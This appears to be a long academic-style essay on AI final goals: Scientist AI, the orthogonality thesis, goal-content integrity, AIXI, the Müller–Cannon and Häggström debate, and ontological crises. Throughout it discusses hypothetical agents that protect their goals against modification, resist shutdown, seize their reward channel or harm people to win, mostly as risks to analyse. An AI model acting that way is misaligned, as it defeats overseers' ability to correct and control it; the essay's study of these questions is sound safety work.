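Choosing which hypotheses to consider is harder to leave to people, because a system may do it thousands of times while answering one question. LawZero's design gives this job to a *generator*, which may propose anything, even a misleading argument. A separate *estimator* judges how probable each statement is. This resembles using Lean to check proofs, where the check doesn't depend on why the model proposed an idea. But the estimator is a trained network that can make mistakes. It also can't assess hypotheses that the generator never proposes, so a biased generator could still influence the answer by omitting some.

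### When an answer changes the outcome

A system can acquire a preference about the world even if its only standard is accuracy. For example, it might publish a forecast of whether a bank will fail. If it gives a 98% chance of failure, customers withdraw their money and the chance becomes 98%. If it gives 10%, they stay calm and the chance is 10%. Both forecasts are correct, but the average Brier penalty, which is lower for better forecasts, is about 0.02 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A system trained to minimize the penalty on its published forecasts would therefore learn to publish the first, making the bank likely to fail.

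Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove this incentive by never rewarding the system for how its published forecasts turn out. The system only answers hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the published forecast were 10%. If several forecasts would each prove correct if published, a rule outside the predictor picks one, perhaps the one with the lowest risk of harm.

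That rule ranks some outcomes above others, but people have written it down and can change it. It is harder to get the hypothetical answers right, because the fixed data may contain few similar cases. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

### A loop around the predictor

Even a perfectly neutral predictor could become part of an agent. A user could ask it what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, have a program carry out the suggested action, add the result to the next question and repeat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this loop and acknowledges that someone might build it deliberately or by accident.

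In reply, LawZero's designers would restrict access to the system, block questions about what an agent would do, and use another copy to reject requests that are likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks on the larger system around it. None of these measures would stop someone who had a full copy of the predictor and could remove the filters. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions, which the July safety argument doesn't cover.

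This is a strong objection to the idea that a system without goals would be safe no matter who used it, but a much weaker one to the idea that such a system is possible. The program that runs the loop supplies the goal, much as the dispatcher supplies the depot robot's scores, and the same predictor could be used in a different loop with the opposite goal.

### Would Scientist AI be AGI?

A Scientist AI that only answered questions, however much it knew, would not be AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems". It would also fail Thomas's definition, because it couldn't create or revise its own objectives. No one could score it with Legg and Hutter's formula without first connecting its answers to actions.

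A system without a goal of its own could do much better under definitions that test only abilities. Under Burnell and colleagues' framework, the lack of a goal wouldn't count against it. It would need its generator to write text and propose plans, but a person could set every task.

Memory would be a bigger obstacle. The predictor starts afresh with each question, so it would score nothing for storing long-term memories. That would cap its total at 90% under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires 100%. Engineers could give it a notes file like the ones Astra kept in its games. But the 2025 proposal avoids feeding the system's answers and new observations back into later questions, because someone could use that feedback to turn it into an agent. Memory alone wouldn't give the system a goal, but it would help an outer loop pursue one.

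## Would a general intelligence revise its final goal?

A Scientist AI would have no goal of its own to revise. Many arguments about advanced AI concern a system that does have a final goal, and they differ on what would happen to that goal as the system became more intelligent. The system might pursue the goal forever, however silly it was, or might come to question whether it was worth pursuing.

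### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis* because it treats intelligence and goals like two axes at right angles on a graph. For example, a superintelligence might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

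In Bostrom's thesis, "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He says "almost any" because a very simple system might have no room to store a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that these combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible, not that they are equally likely or that engineers would know how to build a superintelligence with the goal they wanted.

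Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be brilliant at arranging his schedule so that all his suffering falls on Tuesdays.

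The thesis also doesn't depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that scenarios with paperclip-obsessed machines are highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect goals and abilities to be linked in anything that evolved. But Bostrom claims only that someone could build a mind in which they are separate, and the argument doesn't rule that out. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a weaker version of Bostrom's thesis that is easier to defend, namely that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

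### Why an agent might protect its goal

A system could start with any goal and still lose it later. Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent would usually try to prevent this, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future. He calls this *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to final goals, since an agent will change its subgoals whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final goal.

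In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goal. They accept that dropping a goal makes an agent less likely to achieve it, but they argue that the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it still has.

Suppose Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves the goal. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic objects that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and is choosing something that will defeat it.

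Who is right depends on how an agent scores its future. Imagine that the depot robot earns 500 points a day for delivering parcels, and that it could rewrite its goal so that it cared only about being switched on. By the new standard, every day would be worth 1,000 points. A commenter in the same discussion distinguishes two sums that an agent might maximise:

Σ V₀(s_t) or Σ V_t(s_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world on day *t*, V₀ is the agent's present standard, and V_t is the standard it will have on day *t*. A robot that maximises the first sum refuses the change, because a day without deliveries has no value by its present standard. A robot that maximises the second sum accepts the change, and would accept an even easier goal if it found one.

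The critic is therefore right about agents that judge the whole future by their present goal. Southan and colleagues seem right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent judge the future this way. The commenter expects people to build such agents anyway, because humans roughly do so themselves and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AI systems that don't.

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes change that goal. Bostrom gives four kinds of case, including the following three. Other agents might refuse to make deals with it until they can see that it values keeping its word. They might also care about its goals for their own reasons and reward it for changing them. Or the agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

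The fourth case is about storage. Suppose the depot robot's scores include a rule for parcels that contain live animals. If storing the rule loses the robot 1 point, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rule will ever save it 100 points, the rule saves 0.1 points on average, so the robot should delete it.

Designers could also try to give an agent a goal it has no reason to protect. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal can be modified so that accepting updates to it is the best policy, as long as the original goal doesn't concern the agent's own goals. Under a further condition, an agent with the modified goal performs just as well by the original goal until an update arrives.

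### AIXI, an agent that cannot question its reward

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent called *AIXI*, which is as general as an agent can be and never revises its goal. It would get the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that he later defined with Legg.

Like Solomonoff's ideal learner, AIXI considers every program that a universal computer can run and gives shorter ones more weight. But AIXI also acts. In each cycle it follows the plan π that gives the highest value of

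Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

The sum includes every program *q* that fits everything that has happened so far. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and R(q, π) is the total reward AIXI would receive by the last cycle if *q* described the world and AIXI followed plan π. A plan can include instructions such as "try this, and stop if it doesn't work".

Suppose AIXI faces two levers and only two programs remain. In a 10-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives none. In an 11-bit program, the left lever gives 0.5 and the right lever gives 1. The shorter program has twice the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 2/3.

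With one pull remaining, AIXI chooses the left lever, because the right one yields only 1/3 on average. With three pulls remaining, choosing the left lever each time would yield 1.5. Starting with the right lever and switching to the left if it yields nothing would give a total of 3 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of about 1.67. AIXI therefore tries the right lever first, without any built-in curiosity, because exploring raises its expected total reward.

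The formula gives AIXI no way to judge whether reward is worth having. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that such systems have no room for revising their reward functions. But AIXI's reward does not tie it to one task. A comment on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* points out that AIXI receives its reward through an input channel. If a dispatcher began rewarding deliveries of newspapers instead of medicines, AIXI would deliver newspapers. It would also take control of the channel and reward itself if it predicted that this would work.

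Nobody can build AIXI, for the same reasons that nobody can build Solomonoff's learner. AIXI also can't model itself exactly, because all its hypotheses are computable and it isn't. It therefore can't properly consider rewriting its own formula. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) adds that nobody could write in advance a function that scores every state of the world for a complex goal. A real AGI would therefore have to learn its standard of evaluation.

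AIXI is a poor guide to how real systems will behave, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that succeeding at a huge range of tasks logically requires a goal that can change. After enough conversation, AIXI could predict what a moral philosopher would say about its reward, but it would use the prediction only to get more reward.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examined the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct it as having two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

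They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a system would need *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and so includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

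One could try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. Something would then have to stop a superintelligence from giving up a terrible goal, and Müller and Cannon consider four possibilities. The system might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect on them but never do so, reflect but never revise a goal, or revise its goal but fail to act on the new one. They reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so each possibility would need a substantial new argument.

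The other way to repair the argument is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon doubt that this would make a machine dangerous enough. A chess program deals only with the 64 squares of its board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could play better with more computing power, or by getting rid of the people who might switch it off. It would then be considering things outside the game, as a parent does when letting a child win because the point is for both of them to have fun. They ask why a system that can do this would not also examine its own goal.

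They illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. According to the standard argument, it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or even conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly could not think that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination might cause suffering, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think the line between the thoughts it can and can't have looks arbitrary.

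Their other main example is less convincing. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes. But a general who decides to lose a battle does so to win the war, which means she is revising her subgoals to serve a final goal that stays the same.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He thinks the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence, and he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He also answers the four possibilities one by one.

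| What might keep a bad goal in place | Müller and Cannon | Häggström |
|---|---|---|
| The system can't reflect on its goals | Humans can | A superintelligence can, by definition |
| It can reflect but doesn't | Humans do | It sometimes would, but nobody knows how often |
| It reflects but never revises | Humans sometimes revise | This is right, apart from special cases |
| It revises but doesn't act on the new goal | Humans do act | This is impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

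Most of the disagreement is about the third row. Häggström imagines a superintelligence that makes paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and this usually favors keeping the goal it has.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-maximising machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and give up its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found an aim that was worthier by some deeper standard.

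In the special cases, changing the goal serves the old goal. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker, reads its code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the paperclip maker refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips in a heap as big as Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The paperclip maker expects more paperclips if it obeys, so it rewrites its goal.

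Häggström notes that such blackmail works under both classical theories of rational choice. It seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed theory whose advocates want agents to be immune to it.

His answer to the Go example depends on two meanings of "accessible". A thought can be accessible because the system can consider whether it is true, or because the system can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that we can, including whether killing people is bad. But greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false.

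Müller and Cannon's list includes the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, this claim is false, and a clever Go machine would judge it false. One could restate the claim as "killing all humans breaks the Ten Commandments". The machine could accept that as true without changing its goal.

Häggström sees human flexibility about goals as a sign of confusion. People don't know what they ultimately want, so they try one life plan after another until something feels right, and others can easily influence them. A machine with a clear final goal would not need this flexibility.

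### If there are moral facts

Häggström admits that his defence might fail if morality is objective. For it to fail in this way, moral facts would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each had an even chance of being true and the three were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be one in eight.

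He also concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular. He had said a machine that abandoned paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal. But this assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of that kind, which would be false if moral knowledge compelled every intelligent agent.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that people who expect moral knowledge to make a superintelligence good have misunderstood the view that moral judgments motivate action. Even a machine that obeyed objective morality might not be safe. If only pleasure had value, the machine might have a duty to replace human brains with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that objective ethics might favour human extinction.

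Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could picture a system's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas all paths would end at the same point if moral knowledge compels every intelligent agent. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of possible endpoints, and the designers would then need to start the system near a good one.

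Both sides think a superintelligence could reason about ethics, and Müller and Cannon don't claim to have shown that AI is safe. The two sides disagree about whether some goals can be better than others in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and whether recognizing this would motivate an agent that had wanted something else. Cases in which people seem to change their final goals can't settle this, because Häggström can always say that they were discovering what they had wanted all along.

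Häggström is more convincing about what reflection alone can do, because being able to examine a goal doesn't supply a reason to reject it. But his reply works best for a machine with a single, well-defined final goal that it uses to judge everything. If real systems have to learn their standards, they may be as unsure of their final goals as we are of ours, and reflection could then change their behaviour a great deal.

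### Totschnig on goals that need a justification

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks people's confusion about what they want explains only some of their changes of direction. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he uses "full autonomy" to mean the ability to decide one's own final goal. He argues against what he calls the *finality argument*, that a rational agent never changes its final goal because no higher goal could justify the change.

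His main objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world. He gives two reasons. The first is that an agent has to understand its goal in terms of its own concepts, which may change as it learns. The second is about whether the agent accepts the goal at all, and it has three steps:

1. A general AI would understand the world in general, including its own construction and history.
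2. It would therefore understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle, and that a goal with no such backing is irrelevant.
3. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

Those goals would depend on where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, reason, evolution, and the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever is right. His prediction seems least plausible if values come from the agent's will, because an AI built to make paperclips could then endorse that goal.

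The second step is also doubtful. A general AI would surely know that people ask for reasons behind goals, but a final goal is by definition one an agent pursues for its own sake. If a goal has authority only because it serves a value, then serving that value looks like the real final goal, and we can ask what gives the value its authority. Either the chain of justifications never ends, or the agent accepts something without further justification. Totschnig doesn't explain why the AI couldn't stop at the goal its makers gave it.

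The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) replied in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which describes a system with goals at several levels. Its top goal is to serve humanity, and a lower goal is to make paperclips. Once there are enough paperclips, the system picks a different product that would do people more good.

Totschnig would probably say that this system lacks full autonomy because its top goal never changes. Dennis doubts this, since most people who watched the system take up and drop projects as circumstances changed would call it autonomous. She also suggests that people might be able to give a system its values instead of leaving it to discover them. A fully autonomous AI could then still be friendly if we managed to specify our values accurately.

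Dennis agrees with Totschnig that a system's goal may change, but for a less philosophical reason. The finality argument assumes an agent that always finds the best action and predicts its effects perfectly. A real agent has limited time and an imperfect model of the world, so it might change its goal without meaning to. Suppose a system rewrites part of itself 300 times, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of altering its goal unnoticed. The chance that the original goal survives every rewrite is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An accident like this wouldn't make the system autonomous in Totschnig's sense, and there is no reason to expect the new goal to be wiser.

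### Deutsch against fixed rewards

David Deutsch thinks that AGI must create explanations, and he argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that a fixed goal would prevent it from doing so. He begins with chess programs, whose goal has always been checkmate. He credits every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design to confining the program's search more and more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate.

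Deutsch believes that giving an AGI a fixed goal is exactly the wrong way to build one. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have such ideas, because its designers have excluded them to make it good at chess. Deutsch writes that "Objectives are ideas like any others", so a thinker creates and improves them as it goes along. He thinks controlling an AGI with a stream of rewards and punishments would be "poison" to its creativity.

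He draws his evidence from prehistory, arguing that early humans had the mental ability to innovate but made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures trained children to seek approval and avoid punishment. He concludes that forcing creativity in a single direction makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen problems. But those cultures punished new ideas of every kind, whereas a fixed final goal could reward any new idea that helped to achieve it.

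When OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, it was working toward a fixed goal that somebody else had chosen, but it still invented a code that specialists found strange and new. This is good evidence that a system can be creative in how it pursues a goal even when the goal is fixed.

Deutsch could answer that people chose the problem. Human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", he says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He was responding to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. Deutsch said this would convince him that the model was generally intelligent. Yet a system whose only final goal was to understand physics might well pick quantum gravity and explain its choice. The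 test would therefore show that the model could choose problems, but not that it could choose its final goal.

At the opposite extreme, David Silver and colleagues have argued that a single reward could produce all the abilities of intelligence. Their example is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, which they say would need perception, memory, language and the social skill to persuade children to make less mess. *Reward is not enough* (2022) answers that the robot needn't develop these abilities. It could, for instance, keep the kitchen spotless by locking everyone out. A fixed reward therefore doesn't guarantee general abilities, but this isn't evidence that it prevents them.

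### Considering, adopting and having to adopt

The parent who lets a child win at chess helps to separate three claims that these arguments often run together.

One claim is that a general system *can consider* other goals. For example, it could explain why a parent might lose a game to a child on purpose, and work out how to lose without the child noticing. This is almost certainly true of any system with broadly human abilities, since those include reasoning about other people's aims. Müller and Cannon's complaint about inaccessible thoughts would be a good objection to anyone who denied this claim, but Bostrom and Häggström don't deny it.

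Another claim is that the system *would adopt* a goal it considered better. For that to happen, a machine built only to win would have to start caring about the child's enjoyment for its own sake. None of the arguments shows that this would happen in general. It depends on whether the machine judges the future by its present goal, on how clearly that goal is defined, and perhaps on whether there are moral facts that motivate anyone who understands them. Engineers can influence at least the first two.

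The remaining claim is that a system *must be able to adopt* new final goals to count as general. Deutsch defends this claim, and it follows from Thomas's definition of AGI. It is false under most other definitions because, as *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes, they don't specify which goals a system pursues.

Someone could still argue that, in practice, general intelligence requires the ability to revise a final goal, even if that ability is never used. A nun who took her vows at twenty and never doubted them is no less intelligent than a friend who has changed careers and causes several times. But she could have changed her mind, and the mental abilities that would have let her do so may also help her cope with unfamiliar situations.

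*Architectural Wisdom* suggests a design that could help test this, with a separate layer for questioning goals above the intelligence that pursues them. If engineers removed that layer and the system still learned new games, proved theorems and handled strange depots as well as before, generality wouldn't depend on being able to revise a final goal. If its performance on unfamiliar problems collapsed, Müller and Cannon's suspicion that the two abilities belong together would look much stronger.

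## What happens to a fixed goal when the system's concepts change?

In the depot robot's scores, "intact" meant an undamaged outside. This became a problem when the robot learned about bottles and delivered a spotless box of broken glass. The robot could get into difficulty without questioning its goal, just by learning something that the goal's wording didn't allow for.

An *ontology* is the set of concepts in which a system describes the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an *ontological crisis*, in which a system replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. The system then can't score outcomes, so it can't plan until it has resolved the crisis.

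### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

The standard example comes from *Diamond maximizer*, in which Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because its definition looks exact. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms.

The article *ontology identification* describes how a fixed goal could fail if the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's world model, each atom is a basic object with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts every atom labeled 6 that is bonded to exactly four others labeled 6. Then the AI discovers nuclear physics. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and no object has the label 6. The function returns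 zero for every possible future, so the AI has no reason to prefer one over another.

If the programmers allow the AI to consider only atomic theories, the simplest one that fits the evidence of quantum physics is that everything the AI sees is a simulation running on a gigantic computer made of classical atoms. The AI would then try to make more diamond in the universe outside the simulation, which doesn't exist.

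The commonsense view is that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and that the AI should carry on making diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* generalizes this: an agent that learns X consists of Y should, by default, value Y as it valued X. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the random motion of particles should go on valuing warmth, not despair that the universe contains none. The article accepts that consistency alone doesn't require this, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent.

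The default works well when the old concept has one counterpart in the new theory, but a concept may have several. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds, so the instruction to count the 6s doesn't settle whether carbon-14 qualifies. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, mentions how the concept of mass changes when special relativity replaces Newton's physics. For Newton, a kilogram of iron has the same mass at any speed. In relativity, its rest mass stays at one kilogram, but its "relativistic mass" rises to 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. An AI told to accumulate mass would have to decide whether to collect more iron or accelerate the iron it had.

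A system could run into this problem without a revolution in physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds. *Ontology identification* predicts that this would happen much earlier than such a revolution. The depot robot ran into the problem just by finding out what was in the boxes.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of states. The translation φ maps each new state to the old states, with a probability for each, and a new state's score is the average of the old scores:

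U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

Here *s* is a new state and *o* is an old one. To choose φ, the method also uses a second translation that goes from old states to new ones. It takes a new state, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. It then compares this with what the new model predicts directly. It does the same in the opposite direction and also compares what each model says the agent's sensors will show. The best pair of translations is the one with the smallest total mismatch. (De Blanc measures mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another.)

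A robot without sensors believes it is in a corridor with two squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. It scores 1 for standing on the right square and 0 for the left. Then it learns that the corridor has three squares.

The two ends correspond to the two old squares. The middle square behaves as much like one as the other, and the smallest mismatch comes from treating it as half left and half right. Its score is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Whether that is a good answer depends on why the makers wanted the robot on the right:

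| Source of the scores | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers want it at a charger on the right wall | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The makers want it away from a leak at the left wall | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| De Blanc's translation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the robot can either stay in the middle or take a gamble that puts it on the right square with probability 0.4 and on the left otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.4 in every row. With de Blanc's translation the robot stays in the middle, which is correct if the makers were worried about the leak and wrong if they wanted it to charge. Both wishes gave the same scores in the two-square model, so no method that uses only the old scores and the two models could distinguish them.

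De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that turned out to have five squares instead of four, with the goal of standing at the right end. The method mapped the new middle square 50.3% to the old second square and 49.6% to the old third. This didn't affect the goal, because both old squares scored 0 and the right end kept its score of 1. If the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the new middle square would have scored about 0.5 and the new fourth square 1. The search got stuck at several different translations, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs.

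The parcel example shows that a translation can be definite and still wrong. Suppose the old model has two outcomes, "intact" and "broken", and the new one adds "whole box, broken bottles". If the robot's sensors show only the cardboard, the method classes the new outcome as "intact", because the new model predicts the same sensor readings for it as the old model does for "intact".

A padded chute could always get boxes to the van on time and without a scratch, but break the bottles inside 30% of the time. If an undamaged box of broken bottles scores 10, like any intact parcel, the chute scores 10 and beats the lift's 8.2. The robot would then use the chute, and 30% of the boxes of bottles it sent that way would reach customers with the bottles broken. If such a box scores −20, like any broken parcel, the chute scores only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

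de Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped that it would prompt other people to find better ones. But the corridor's difficulty isn't a flaw in his particular formula. The makers' reasons were never in the old model, so any better method would need to get them from somewhere else.

### Does new understanding bring new values?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) suspects that the problem goes deeper than translation. In October 2022 he asked whether a mind can gain a lot of new understanding without also changing its values. The main steps of his argument are roughly these:

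1. New understanding exerts control over the rest of the mind. An idea is useful because it supplies predictions, plans and recommendations to parts of the mind that don't understand the idea themselves. Those parts can't fully check that what they receive is neutral.
2. Values depend on language. To prefer some possible worlds to others, a mind has to describe them, and new concepts change which worlds it can describe. Its old values may translate into the new language in more than one way.
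3. If the mind fully integrates the new understanding, its values have therefore shifted.
4. If the mind doesn't integrate it, the understanding comes with a separate agency that can use it, and the two are in conflict.

A mind that learns a great deal would therefore have to accept either changing values or internal conflict.

The first step uses "control" very broadly. Benson-Tilsen himself says that a thermostat exerts control, although it can only loosely be said to have values. The concept of a shifting box changes the depot robot's route without changing how bad a broken parcel is. The step is more worrying when a system depends on advice that it can't check. A robot that bought its routes from an outside service might never notice that they all passed the service's own charging stations. A mind can check an idea by rederiving it from scratch, as one could with the laws of electrical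 circuits, but Benson-Tilsen points out that this takes a lot of work and may still leave some choices open.

The fourth step also seems too strong, because a table of boiling points that nobody has memorised is not a rival agency. The claim is more plausible for a program that keeps finding new understanding by itself. His example is Solomonoff induction, which could find any new idea without changing its own language. Whoever ran it wouldn't automatically understand what it had found.

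He acknowledges most of these limits. He says he uses his terms loosely and that it isn't clear whether integrated understanding has to change an agent's values. He also suggests a way to prevent such a change, which is to let the old agency use the new understanding only when the results have a clear meaning in the old language. So the argument describes a pressure on values to change, and he doesn't present it as proof that they must.

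A mind that lost its goal in this way would be much harder to predict. tsvibt compares a growing mind to Neurath's ship, which its sailors must rebuild at sea. Each new idea can invalidate what an observer knew about the mind's effects. A mind that wanted only one thing would be an exception, because all its new ideas would serve that one thing. An observer could then predict the outcome without knowing the steps, just as you can predict that Garry Kasparov will win a chess game without being able to predict his next brilliant move.

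tsvibt returned to the question in *Ah Motiva 2* (November 2025), arguing that a mind has to be able to refer to something in order to value it. Someone who likes blueberries relies on eyes, hands and memory to find them, so the liking isn't a separate item stored in one place. The mind also refers to the real thing and not just to its current idea of it, so the reference has to stay open to whatever the mind later discovers.

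His main example is people who want a parliament to govern them. They want a certain process to make decisions, including about matters nobody has thought of yet, rather than any particular budget or law. Such a *process value* can survive a change of concepts because it doesn't list the things it applies to. But the parliament must be able to take in new ways of thinking. If it can't understand a powerful new technology, people with other values will use the technology to replace it.

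This seems to be an improvement on the choice between drift and conflict, because a mind could keep one value through any amount of learning. But it has a serious drawback for anyone who wanted a particular result. A parliament can keep its rules for three centuries while reversing nearly all its laws. Similarly, an AI committed only to a process for interpreting "diamond" might keep following that process long after it had stopped making what we now call diamonds.

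### Using new concepts cautiously

Benson-Tilsen proposes that the system act only where the new description has a clear meaning in the old one. A diamond-making system that followed this rule would use nuclear physics to build better machines, but it would count only clear cases as diamond, so it would avoid carbon-14.

Even this rule is harder to follow than it sounds. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms. If somebody made one out of wood, about ten billion of its atoms would be carbon-14, so a strict maker would have to reject it or sort the atoms first. The rule also works only if the system can recognise unclear cases, and the broken bottles seemed like a clear case because an unscratched box was a perfect example of "intact" in the old ontology.

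A *conservative concept* handles the bottles better because it relies on examples rather than an old definition. The article *conservative concept* describes it as a simple boundary that includes the positive examples and as little else as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, "odd numbers" includes 50, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" includes 9, and "primes from 3 to 19" includes 7. "Only those four numbers" is narrower still, but it just lists the examples.

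Another example is a machine that has to make a burrito after seeing five good ones. If it learned the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things, the programmers would have to think of every poison and show it a burrito containing each one. If it learned a narrow rule instead, they could hope the rule would exclude all poisons, because none of the five good burritos contained any.

The depot robot could do the same with its delivery records, using its new concepts to redescribe the parcels that satisfied customers. It would find that the bottles in them were nearly always whole, so a narrow concept of a good delivery would exclude the box of broken glass. This works only if the records contain the right information, such as what was inside the boxes.

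A powerful optimiser looks for whatever scores highest among all the things its concept allows, so if the concept allows even one dangerous case, the optimiser may pick it. *Conservative concept* therefore treats conservatism as one safeguard among several, and suggests that the system could flag unusual steps in its plan for people to check.

### Pointing at the thing itself

People referred to gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons. A goal might survive a change of theory in the same way if it pointed at something in the world instead of describing it. For example, programmers could show an AI photographs of diamonds and tell it to make more of whatever caused the photographs to look as they do.

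The AI's world model would then need to contain causes that someone can identify. AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs that predict AIXI's inputs, and such a program need not contain anything recognisable as a diamond. *Ontology identification* suggests allowing only hypotheses written in a richer causal language, but adds that the best one might simulate some other program, which would make finding the diamond as hard as before.

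Even a clear causal model doesn't settle which cause of a photograph the goal refers to. The lamp, the camera and the photographer all helped produce the image, and a good piece of glass could have produced the same one. The AI also has to aim at the cause rather than the photographs, or it could satisfy its goal by taking over its own webcam.

When the pointer is ambiguous, the AI could ask its programmers. But "programmer" is also a concept, and the AI might lose track of what it refers to. *Ontology identification* describes an AI that looks for programmers made of carbon atoms and finds only quantum fields. For a system that talks to people every day, this seems less of a danger than the programmers having no good answer. If they have never thought about carbon-14, they may not know whether they want it.

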